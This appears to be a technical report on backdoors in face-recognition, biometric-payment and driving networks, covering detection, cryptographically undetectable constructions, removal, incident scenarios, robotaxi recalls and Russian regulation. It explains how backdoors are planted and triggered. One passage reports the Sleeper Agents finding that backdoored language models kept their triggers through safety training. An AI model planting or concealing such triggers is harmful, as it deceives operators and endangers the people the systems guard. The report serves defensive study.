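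At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, the filter would wrongly flag 300 of them if its false alarm rate were 3%. The gate would also have to send every traveller's picture to several outside companies and wait for their answers.

### Running a second network

Model pairing is better suited to open-set systems. The operator runs two recognition networks on the same face and checks whether they agree. Their embeddings are not directly comparable, because each network arranges faces in its own way, so a translator first converts one kind into the other. In its simplest form, the translator is a table of numbers W, chosen on clean faces to minimise

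Σ |W a(x) − b(x)|²,

where a(x) and b(x) are the two networks' embeddings of face x. At the gate, the system computes the cosine similarity of W a(x) and b(x) and raises an alarm if it is too low.

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) gives the example of a network that mistakes Bruce Lee for Rowan Atkinson when the picture contains a checkerboard pattern. A second network without that backdoor still produces an embedding typical of Lee, and the disagreement raises an alarm. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to put the same backdoor into both networks. Comparing two tampered networks can therefore reveal an attack if their triggers differ. But if both developers trained on the same poisoned public dataset, the networks may have learned the same backdoor.

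Pairing would probably also help against an insider, because a clean network would not move triggered faces into the region that the backdoor reserves for them. It helps less when the fault is outside the recognition networks. A tampered detector that passes on a crooked face gives both networks the same bad picture, and a tampered liveness check does not affect whether they agree. An adversarial pattern that works on many clean networks could also fool both.

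### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors described so far look for traces that known attacks leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under common cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test would find.

Their definition works like a game. The inspector receives a network that comes from either honest or tampered training and has to say which. The inspector's advantage is

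|P(alarm, if tampered) − P(alarm, if honest)|.

The advantage is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. An inspector with unlimited time could still find the backdoor, just as someone with unlimited time could guess an encryption key.

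If the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A valid signature hidden in the input overrides the classifier's normal answer. Without the key, no efficient search finds even one such input, and seeing earlier ones does not help to make new ones. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does.

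An inspector with the weights might recognise the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it. The backdoor would also work through a camera only if the image preserved the hidden signature. They write that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some noise, but a bank that accepts uploaded photographs is a more likely victim than a gate that uses its own camera.

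A backdoor that stays hidden from an inspector with all the weights is much harder to build. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved it for a simple kind of network that computes

sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker trains honestly on the customer's data but draws the gᵢ so that they look random while, for a secret pattern k, every gᵢ · k lies about halfway between two whole numbers. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a period, and since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign and the answer flips. To tell these gᵢ from random ones, an inspector would have to solve the kind of lattice problem that new encryption standards rely on to resist quantum computers.

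This network has one hidden layer and chooses between two answers, so it is much simpler than networks that recognise faces or drive trucks. Anyone who sees the same input with and without k can copy the trigger. The proof does not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces.

### Stronger and weaker results since 2022

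*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a flaw in the cosine construction. An attacker without the secret can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples than the secret provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner little advantage.

The paper's own construction gives the owner a real advantage and works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that condenses n inputs into m values, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The owner knows a pattern z such that, for any input x, x and x + z produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n) in detecting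 the backdoor, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With 37,632 input numbers and a first layer of 512 values, that would be about 0.12.

In face recognition, two inputs with the same embedding count as the same person. This kind of backdoor produces such a match only when the two pictures differ by exactly z, so the attacker cannot use it to match his own face to an arbitrary employee's. The first layer of a face network is also normally trained, not left random. Bogdanov and colleagues ran their experiments on small pictures of clothing.

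Choudhary and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by modifying pre-trained image classifiers. They hid a weak signal in the weights of the last layers and covered it with random noise. On a standard dataset of small photographs, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and data, which is little better than guessing.

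The proof behind this attack compares the tampered network with a copy of the original that contains similar noise, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a good detector should accept the noisy copy, because it gives the same answers and has no backdoor. That is reasonable, but an inspector who had the original weights would see that somebody had changed them. The attack also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy would notice a drop at the upper end of that range.

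*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers an encouraging result for defenders facing attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach a network the rule for which inputs count as triggers from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If, for example, the backdoor misses 2% of triggered inputs and reacts to 1% of the others, the defender's copy of the rule will be wrong at most 2% of the time. These attackers therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn.

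The defender still has to get the examples, which may not exist before an attack. Kaneko's proof does not cover whether an inspector can tell that a network has a backdoor. It also leaves out attackers who edit weights or control the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser, Bogdanov, Choudhary and their colleagues. The experiments used only language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, but the proof does not depend on the kind of network.

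### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one option, in which the trainer proves mathematically that he ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The customer must also supply the random numbers or check where they came from, because the cosine backdoor is hidden in them. The same precaution should stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which also changes only the random numbers. Such proofs take much more computing than the training. They suit a customer who rents computers, but not one who relies on the vendor's expertise and buys a finished product.

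Further training on clean data takes fewer resources but is unreliable. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some networks but not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but further training does not change it. A customer adapting the network to new data would notice that the training had no effect, but one who only wanted to remove a backdoor might not.

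The operator can also add different random noise to several copies of each input and average the network's answers. This removes the effect of any trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does. The operator doesn't need to know what the trigger is but has to guess how strong it is, and more noise causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a stronger trigger. Glasses or a sticky note change a face far more than noise can without making it unrecognisable, so averaging is better suited to faint triggers in uploaded files. *From Detection to Correction* reports that a related defence, which requires training several networks, lowers accuracy by 6–16% even on simple data.

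*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove backdoors by using what is known about the correct answers. Suppose that the right answer is always three times the input, and a network computes this correctly except on a few secret inputs. To find the answer for 7, the user picks a random number such as 52, runs the network on 59 and 52, and subtracts the results to get 177 − 156 = 21. Neither 59 nor 52 is likely to be a secret input, even if 7 is one. The user needs no access to the weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor.

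The method depends on a known relation between the correct answers to different inputs. Multiplication has such a relation, but nobody has found an equally exact one that would let a gate work out who is in one photograph from the network's answers about other, random photographs.

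## What an undetected backdoor does, and what limits the damage

Since inspection can miss a backdoor, an operator has to plan for a tampered network that is already in service. The attacker chooses when to trigger a backdoor, so its risk can't be estimated as engineers usually estimate the risk of a random fault, by multiplying how often it occurs by how much harm it does. A gate that wrongly admits one stranger in 10,000 will rarely do so when that stranger could cause serious damage. But an attacker can use the trigger on a night when the control room is nearly empty, come back a week later, and do the same at any other site with a copy of the network.

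The error statistics stay normal in the meantime. If 10,000 people a day pass through a gate and the attacker uses the trigger twice a year, two of that year's 3.65 million entries are false, and the system counts both as correct matches.

### A stranger enters a guarded site

Suppose an insider enrols at a chemical plant while wearing the trigger, and an accomplice wearing it passes through the turnstile months later. The log contains a routine entry with the insider's name, the time, a passed liveness check and a similarity score above the threshold. If the accomplice sabotages equipment, he endangers the staff and perhaps the neighbours, and people notice within hours. If he copies documents, only the company suffers, and it may never find out.

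An investigation would start with the insider, because his name is in the log. He may have a good alibi, which could be the first hint that the recognition system failed. Investigators can learn much more if the gate keeps a picture of every entry. A person can compare the face with the staff photograph, and a clean recognition network can search months of old pictures for other false entries. If the gate keeps only names and scores, investigators have no pictures to check, although this protects staff privacy better.

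### A wanted person passes the cameras

In surveillance, the attacker wants to avoid a match and does not need an insider. A backdoor could make the detector miss his face or move his embedding away from the one on the watch list. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this kind of evasion, so their survival rates do not apply to it. They cite research on object detectors in which a trigger makes the detector miss an object.

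The log would contain either no face or one more face below the threshold, like those of thousands of passers-by. If the operator deletes such records quickly to protect privacy, that trace is lost too. The police would probably learn of the miss only after the person had committed a crime and somebody had gone through the video by hand. The victims would have no reason to connect the crime with a recognition network.

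Adding cameras helps little if they all use the same backdoored network. Suppose a clean network misses a wanted person at one camera in ten, and the misses are independent. His chance of passing five cameras unrecognised is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a trigger hides him 90% of the time at each camera, his chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real misses are not fully independent, since a cap pulled low hides a face from all five cameras. A cap and a mask might also prevent recognition without a backdoor, so the backdoor is most useful where a covered face attracts attention.

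### A payment approved from home

If a bank lets customers approve payments by face or voice, a tampered liveness check exposes ordinary customers to fraud. The attacker submits a customer's photograph or cloned voice together with the trigger. The customer may notice within minutes if the bank messages her about each payment, or weeks later if she only reads her statements. The log would record a live customer and a correct match, and the bank could use it as evidence that she approved the payment herself.

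A dishonest customer can use a tampered recognition network to defraud the bank. The customer enrols with the trigger, an accomplice in another city empties the account, and the customer proves that he was in hospital at the time and demands his money back. The bank's records of the device, the network address and the recipient would be more useful than the biometric log, because they do not depend on the recognition network.

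An attacker can commit this fraud remotely, so they could try it on many accounts in one evening. A bank can limit its losses by delaying the first payment to a new recipient and capping the total it pays out on biometric approval alone.

### A fleet that shares one model

People notice at once when a driverless truck leaves its lane, but may take much longer to find the cause. The camera might have recorded a rider where the network predicted an empty road. An ordinary recognition error would leave the same record, so investigators would probably suspect that first. To test for a backdoor, they could replay the scene with objects removed or recoloured, or look for the same object in recordings of other crashes.

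A recall of Waymo's robotaxis shows that a whole fleet can share a fault. On faster roads, the cars could slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect. A bad batch of brake parts would normally affect only some cars. Waymo used its software records to identify the vehicles to recall, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it could give every car an interim update by 20 April, the day of the first incident. An attacker who controlled the update server could distribute a backdoor just as fast.

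A fast update may still fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before its lights had stopped flashing. Waymo had already updated the software in all of them when it filed the report. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether that update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

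Closed motorway lanes were another recurring problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 units, by NHTSA's count, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles.

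None of these faults was a backdoor, and the developer could study each of them because they kept happening on ordinary roads. A backdoor would give a developer less evidence to study. If no incident followed an update, the reason might only be that the attacker had not used the trigger again.

### Two checks that fail together

The usual protection against a faulty check is a second one. The chance that both wrongly accept somebody is

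P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

If the checks are independent, the second factor is the second check's own error rate. The table below assumes that a clean check wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000 and that a trigger fools a tampered network 90% of the time.

| The two checks | Chance that both accept the attacker |
|---|---|
| Independent and clean | 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 1 in 100 million |
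| One tampered, one clean and unaffected by the trigger | 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 1 in 11,000 |
| Both use the same tampered network | 0.9 = 9 in 10 |

The bottom row applies when both checks use the same picture, so a trigger that fools one also fools the other. If they used separate pictures and the trigger failed independently in each, the chance of fooling both would be 0.9², or 81%.

An operator does not know which row applies. If c is the probability that both checks rest on one tampered network, and they are otherwise clean and independent, an attacker with the trigger gets in with a probability of

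0.9c + (1 − c) × 0.00000001.

Even if c is only one in 1,000, the result is about 0.0009, which is 90,000 times the advertised one in 100 million. Making each check ten times more accurate would hardly change that result. To reduce the risk, the operator has to make a shared backdoor less likely.

The two checks should therefore come from different suppliers, be trained on different data and use different sensors. With one supplier, a single dishonest employee may be able to tamper with both. Two suppliers are not enough if both started from the same public network or training set, so a buyer also has to ask where each network came from. A separate sensor helps because a pattern on someone's glasses does not appear in a fingerprint scan. Requiring both checks does reject more legitimate users. If each check independently turns away 2% of legitimate staff, the pair turns away 1 − 0.98², or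 about 4%.

Le Roux and colleagues think an attacker could plant matching backdoors in two or more networks, but with more difficulty, because the attacker would have to compromise a separate source for each network. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), which proposes using a vision-language model to check another network, states that compromising two independent pipelines at once is well beyond the standard threat model. That judgement is reasonable if the pipelines really are independent.

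Several networks running in sequence do not provide this protection if each does a different job. In a face recognition system, for example, one tampered network can be enough for a backdoor to work.

### What has happened so far

Confirmed cases of a backdoor trained into a deployed biometric or driving system are hard to find. In 2019, the University of Chicago reported no documented criminal uses. *Neural Trojans* (Ivezic, 2026) lists real attacks through model files but none of this kind. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a working backdoor may leave only routine log entries, and a company that found one might not disclose it.

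Attackers have used public model files to spread ordinary malicious code. Ivezic, the founder of a security consultancy, writes that the software company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face in February 2024. One opened a remote connection to the attacker. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two models whose unusual compression kept the site's scanner from examining them. JFrog also found three serious flaws in the scanner, which its developers fixed in September 2025. These cases involved executable code rather than backdoors in the weights, but attackers could distribute a tampered network the same way.

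Attackers may not need to attack the neural network. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky reported 24 vulnerabilities in biometric access terminals made by ZKTeco. One let a specially made QR code pass as a legitimate user's. Replacing a suspect face-recognition network therefore does not secure a door if such a terminal is left unpatched.

The closest precedents for vehicles are stoppages. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and a surge of these requests delayed the answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock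 mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark lights. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some stopped robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The police cited a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). An ifeng commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to the cloud platform that triggered the cars' programmed emergency stop. It also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for almost two hours. Neither the police nor Baidu appears to have confirmed that cause.

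China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that permits were in force again by July. Most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers 100 days after the stoppage, according to the ifeng commentary.

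Independent breakdowns could not produce such an event. If each of 1,000 cars broke down at random once in 1,000 hours, the chance of 100 breakdowns in the same hour would be far below one in 10¹⁰⁰. A shared dependency, such as the cloud connection or a common network, makes simultaneous breakdowns possible. The stoppages also mean that an operator cannot assume that stopping the car is a safe response to every suspected backdoor.

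### Records of data and weights

An operator can at least establish where a network came from and who has handled it since. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single weight changes that number. The publisher computes the model's hash and signs it with a secret key. The operator computes the hash again and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the signed one.

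Ivezic reports that the chip company NVIDIA has signed the models in its catalogue since March 2025. He advises operators to record the hash of any unsigned model file when it arrives. This protects the file only from then on and, like any signature, cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there.

Hashes can protect training data too. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Carlini and colleagues, whose work Ivezic summarises, found that an attacker could buy expired addresses and control at least 0.01% of the pictures in either of two such collections for under $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has some 400 million pictures, 0.01% is about 40,000. LAION then published hashes that let developers reject any picture that has changed. The hashes do not help if a picture was already poisoned when somebody added it to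 the list.

A useful record also names the base network, the training program, everyone who could change the weights, and the tests the network passed. The record has to continue after training because developers often compress a network by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. Ivezic notes that the result is a different file from the one the testers examined, so each compressed or compiled version needs its own hash and tests.

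### Limits that do not depend on the network

A second factor, such as a card or a code, works well against someone who impersonates an unwilling victim. If the bank requires a secret key stored on the customer's phone, the attacker with a cloned voice would also need that phone. But a second factor does little against the insider's attack, because the insider can hand over his card and tell his accomplice the code, which is what the face check was meant to prevent. Supervised enrolment works better against this attack, but a bank that enrols customers through their phones has no staff present to notice a trigger.

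A simple monitor without a neural network can catch some false entries. It could refuse to admit an employee who is already inside, is on leave, or logged in from home five minutes earlier. These rules compare the name the network reports with facts it does not control. They would miss an intruder admitted under the name of an insider who stays at home on a working day and does not log in. Similarly, a separate program can check a vehicle's planned path. It should be simple enough to test thoroughly and should not get its list of obstacles from the network it supervises.

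Manual fallback needs enough people. If officers take one minute to check each traveller's passport, 10,000 travellers a day require about 167 hours of work, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. An agency that has dismissed those officers cannot switch off its gates for long. Remote support for cars also needs enough staff. If 600 cars need help at once and 20 people each take 30 seconds per request, the last car waits 15 minutes.

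Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US regulator, told Reuters after the San Francisco outage that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. According to the ifeng commentary, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would instead require cars to handle lost connections and failed remote assistance with their own systems. That would help in an outage, but a car with a backdoor in its driving network could not rely on that network for the fallback.

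### Going back to a clean network

Once somebody suspects a backdoor, the operator has to find every system that contains the network or a version derived from it. Ivezic recommends an inventory for this reason. The operator should also save a copy of the suspect weights and the recorded inputs before replacing anything, because investigators will need them and the law may require a report.

The quickest remedy is to roll back to an earlier version, but this helps only if that version has no backdoor. If the backdoor came with a base network that the developer adopted in version 2, versions 2 to 5 may all contain it. Rolling back to version 1 would bring back whatever faults the later versions had fixed. After the rollback, the update system should also reject any version whose hash matches a known tampered one, or the attacker could have that version reinstalled.

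Repairing the tampered network is less reliable. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers had tested the vast majority of these defences only against outdated attacks with false labels, and had almost never reported the computing time or memory needed. Ivezic also describes *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by the AI company Anthropic, in which further safety training did not reliably remove backdoors from language models. Training on examples of the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These results don't rule out repairing a face or driving network, but an operator of critical infrastructure has good reason to prefer training from scratch on checked data.

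The new network then has to pass the acceptance tests again, and any approval that applied only to the old version has to be renewed. For recognition systems, the operator must also choose a new threshold, because a similarity score of 0.6 may mean something different in the new network.

Replacing the recognition network (the feature extractor) creates a further problem, because the stored embeddings become unusable. Training does not determine where in the embedding space each person lies, only how similar the embeddings are to each other. Suppose that R rotates all embeddings in the same way. Then

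(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b,

so the rotated network would recognise people exactly as well as the original. But comparing a new embedding Ra with an old one b gives a meaningless number.

In a small example with two numbers per face, the old network gives Anna (1, 0) and Boris (0, 1). The new network rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, so it gives Anna (0, 1). Her similarity to her own stored embedding is now 0, and her similarity to Boris's is 1. With 512 numbers, such an accidental match is very unlikely. Similarities between unrelated directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√512, or 0.044, so the gate would reject nearly everybody at any sensible threshold.

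If the operator has kept the enrolment pictures, it can run them through the new network. At 1,000 pictures per second, a database the size of Aadhaar's, with 1.34 billion people, would take about 16 days. Reprocessing should also end the insider's attack, unless the trigger hides so much of the face that even a clean network mistakes different people for each other. Someone should therefore check the pictures for odd accessories. Passport gates avoid most of this work because they compute the embedding from the photograph in the passport's chip each time.

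An operator that deleted the pictures to protect privacy has to enrol everyone again. At three minutes each, 5,000 employees would take 250 hours, or about 31 working days at a single desk. In the meantime, a translator like those used in model pairing could convert the old embeddings, but this would lose some accuracy, and the old embeddings would still have come from a tampered network. If only the detector or the liveness check was tampered with, the stored embeddings may remain usable. A new detector can align faces slightly differently, though, so the operator should test for that.

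Re-enrolment is also an opportunity for fraud. A bank that asks a million customers to record their voices again must identify each of them without the voice check, and criminals will send customers fake requests to re-enrol. Re-enrolment at a plant is easier to secure, because staff can come to the security office with an identity card and take off their glasses for the new photograph.

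## What the law requires of neural networks in critical infrastructure

As of October 2026, no binding rule in Russia, the EU, the United States or China appears to require owners of face recognition gates or driverless fleets to test their neural networks for backdoors. The rules in force mostly protect the computers, program code and personal data around a network. The EU has adopted a requirement to guard against poisoned data and models, but it applies only from December 2027 and does not cover most passport gates. A Russian bill would make state regulators responsible for checking some models for undeclared functions. The Bank of Russia has issued the most detailed instructions, but they are only recommendations.

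An operator needs to know whether each set of rules requires the owner to find out where the training data and weights came from, whether it requires anyone to test for hidden behaviour, and who is responsible for the harm if a backdoor is discovered after years of use.

### Law 187-FZ and the owner's duties

Under Law 187-FZ, the owner of an object first decides which category it belongs to and sends the result within ten days to FSTEC, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control. FSTEC, which regulates technical security, has 30 days to check it. The register of significant objects lists the programs and equipment each object uses, so FSTEC can see which recognition product a plant has installed. The law does not require information about the data the developer used to train the product or the network the developer started from.

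All owners of CII must immediately report computer attacks and incidents to the state attack-detection system run by the FSB, Russia's security service. Banks must also report them to the Bank of Russia. Owners of significant objects must meet FSTEC's security requirements and admit its inspectors, who come every three years and after any incident with harmful consequences. If a plant replaces its recognition network a week after a routine inspection, the next routine inspection is almost three years away.

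The law's definitions fit backdoors badly. A computer attack is a deliberate action by software or hardware on a CII object. Someone who poisons a public collection of faces is altering data that does not yet belong to any object, and an accomplice who later wears a red hat to trigger the backdoor is hardly using software or hardware. The term "incident" is wider and covers any disruption of an object's work or breach of its information security, whatever the cause. If a gate admits a stranger under an insider's name, that is arguably an incident, even if every entry in the gate's log looks normal. An owner who discovers this would be safer reporting it than relying on a narrow reading of the law.

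Law 187-FZ sets no penalties and refers to other legislation. Smakova and colleagues describe a bill, registered in the State Duma in November 2025, that would fine organisations 100,000 to 500,000 roubles and officials 10,000 to 50,000 roubles for breaking the rules for operating CII. Article 274.1 of the Criminal Code already makes it a crime to create or distribute programs "or other computer information" that one knows to be meant for unlawful interference with CII. Weights plausibly count as computer information, so an engineer who planted a backdoor in the neural network controlling a power company's gate could face prosecution. A supplier who unknowingly passed on a tampered network probably could not be prosecuted, and the owner would then have to rely on its contract with the supplier. If a driverless truck injures someone, the Civil Code generally makes the truck's owner liable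 even without fault, and the owner can try to recover the money from the supplier.

### Code tests for significant objects

FSTEC's Order 239 of December 2017 sets the security requirements for significant objects, and Order 235 covers the owner's security staff and procedures. Since 2023, Order 239 has required tests of new application software. These tests include static analysis, which examines the source code without running it, and fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails.

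Both tests look for faults in code. A backdoored network runs on the same code as a clean one and does not crash when the trigger appears. Fuzzing, like any random search, is unlikely to find the trigger, and if it did, the tester would still have to notice that the network's answer was wrong. A supplier can therefore pass both tests without cheating and still deliver a tampered network.

### Registers of Russian and trusted software

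Law 58-FZ amended Law 187-FZ in 2025, and since September 2025 the software that owners use on significant objects has had to come from the register of Russian programs. Law 325-FZ, in force since 1 March 2026, added a register for programs that companies develop for their own use. According to the law firm KKMP's *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта* (2026), software on any CII object must now appear in one of the two registers. In the January 2026 text of Law 187-FZ, before Law 325-FZ took effect, the duty covered only significant objects, so owners of other CII objects should check the current wording.

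Law 325-FZ also created a register of "trusted" software, which gets the highest priority in purchases for significant objects. To register a program, a developer needs a testing centre's approval, full access to the source code, and facilities in Russia for building and testing the program in isolation. Updates must come from servers in Russia and need the user's consent. The developer must also fix any vulnerability within 30 days of its publication in FSTEC's threat database. That deadline is reasonable for a faulty line of code, but a developer who had to train a face-recognition network from scratch on checked data and test it again might well miss it.

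The control over updates helps stop someone from sending a tampered network to every customer. The rules cover much less of how the network was made. They forbid paying foreigners to develop the software, but this ban does not cover a developer who downloads a pre-trained foreign network for free. Only the rights holder and Russian contractors may develop trusted software, and it is unclear whether this excludes a network already trained abroad. It is also unclear whether a file of weights needs its own entry in a register. KKMP points out that the AI bill treats a model as a kind of computer program but leaves this question open.

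Owners must also switch to trusted combinations of hardware and software on significant objects by 1 January 2030. A combination is trusted if it is listed in the register of Russian electronics, its software meets the rules for significant objects and, where it protects information, it has a document from FSTEC or the FSB. This reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, but a Russian employee could still poison the data.

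### Order 117 and AI in state systems

FSTEC's Order 117 of 11 April 2025 deals with AI directly. According to ibtrans.ru's *As of March 1, 2026, the Requirements for protecting information* (2026), the order replaced Order 17 of 2013 and covers the information systems of state bodies, state unitary enterprises and state institutions. It does not bind a private bank or haulage company. Korotkova and Selifanov (2026) compare the two orders in *Разработка подхода к автоматизации выбора мер защиты ГИС в переходный период* and find that the new one has a wider scope and adds categories of protective measures.

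Clauses 60 and 61 cover AI. Basharin (2026), of Swordfish Security, summarises them in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ*. Clause 60 requires protection for data, models, their parameters and the processes that use them. Weights are parameters, so an operator who lets outsiders change them would break this clause. It is less clear that the clause obliges the operator to investigate weights that were tampered with before they arrived.

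Clause 61 requires statistical criteria for recognising unreliable answers and a procedure for responding to them. Such criteria can show that a network has become less accurate, for example after the operator installs new cameras. They would not detect a backdoor that an attacker rarely uses, because the gate records the false entries as correct matches.

Smakova and colleagues note that certificates issued under the old order remain valid. A ministry whose face recognition system was certified in 2025 may therefore have met no AI-specific requirements.

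Operators of state systems must also draw up a threat model, which lists the attacks they have to prepare for. They use FSTEC's threat database to do this, and FSTEC added AI to that database in December 2025, according to www1.ru (2025). The new entries include machine learning models, training datasets and LoRA adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a large model's behaviour. Before then, an operator who ignored poisoned data might have claimed that the official list did not include it. Outside the state sector, the head of each organisation decides whether to have a threat model.

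### The methodological document of April 2026

FSTEC's *The composition and content of measures and measures to protect information* (2026), dated 12 April, explains which measures an organisation should take. It applies to CII owners as well as state bodies, so it covers private companies that Order 117 does not. It is a methodological document and mainly sets out how to fulfil binding orders. Lidings' *FSTEC Details Security Measures* (2026), which describes the draft, lists certifying information systems among the document's uses, so the document matters even where a breach carries no separate penalty. Its general principles include minimum access rights, dividing systems into segments and recording what users do in each segment. These measures would make it harder to edit weights unnoticed on a server that holds model files.

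According to Basharin, Section 3.18 deals with AI. He presents a method for testing whether a system meets this document, Order 117 and international guidance. The method has 117 requirements, and he treats about 25 of them as the most important. Testers check datasets for poisoning and unapproved sources and assess the security of pre-trained networks. They verify the exported network as well as the original because a backdoor can stay inactive until somebody compiles the network.

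Much depends on which tools the tester chooses from Basharin's list. ModelScan searches model files for malicious code but cannot find a backdoor in the weights. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, originally from IBM, includes versions of activation clustering and *Neural Cleanse*, which look for backdoors but have the weaknesses described earlier. Basharin expects automatic tools to do 70 to 80% of the work and experts the rest. He leaves a separate profile for CII to a later version.

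State bodies have been working on similar lists. Shoitov's *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a presentation from the digital development ministry, announced a matrix of AI threats for CII and state systems, with trials in Tatarstan and the Novosibirsk and Sakhalin regions. It also mentions the company Gazinformservis, whose matrix for software that uses machine learning lists 61 threats and 141 countermeasures. Realnoe Vremya's *AI will be trained on government data* reports government plans for software to check AI systems for threats to defence and state security, starting with research in 2025 and 2026. None of this work yet gives buyers a test they can require of suppliers.

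### The draft AI law

A bill on AI regulation appeared on the government's portal for draft legislation on 18 March 2026 and is planned to take effect on 1 September 2027. Public consultation closed on 15 April, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. The bill has no legal force unless parliament adopts it and the president signs it, and its wording may change before then.

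The draft bill that KKMP reviewed would allow only "trusted" models from a special register in state information systems and in significant CII objects that belong to state bodies, institutions and enterprises. Each model would have to meet security requirements set by FSTEC and the FSB, with checks for vulnerabilities, undeclared capabilities and resistance to outside interference. An undeclared capability is a function that the documentation leaves out. A backdoor in the weights fits this description well, so the bill comes closer than any Russian rule in force to requiring a search for backdoors.

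If FSTEC and the FSB chose to run only code analysis, a tampered face network would pass. If they reconstructed triggers, they would still need a method for networks that produce embeddings, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. The register would also have to identify each version by its hash, since an update could otherwise add a backdoor to a network that had already passed under the same name.

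The bill addresses a model's origin through two further categories. A "sovereign" model must be developed, trained and run in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, on data compiled there and without foreign components. A "national" model may use some foreign data. These conditions would rule out the foreign pre-trained networks that carry latent backdoors into networks adapted from them. But a trusted model, which need not be sovereign or national, only has to process data in Russia and pass the security and quality checks, so its training data could still come from unknown websites.

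Private owners of CII would not generally have to use trusted models, though the government could require them for particular objects. Digital Watch reports that operators would have to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, which is different from testing for a backdoor trigger.

### The Bank of Russia's recommendations

The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) announced on 16 June the central bank's first document that classifies AI risks and describes how attackers might exploit them. The document explicitly names backdoors, but it uses the wording "it is recommended" throughout, so a bank would not break a rule merely by ignoring it.

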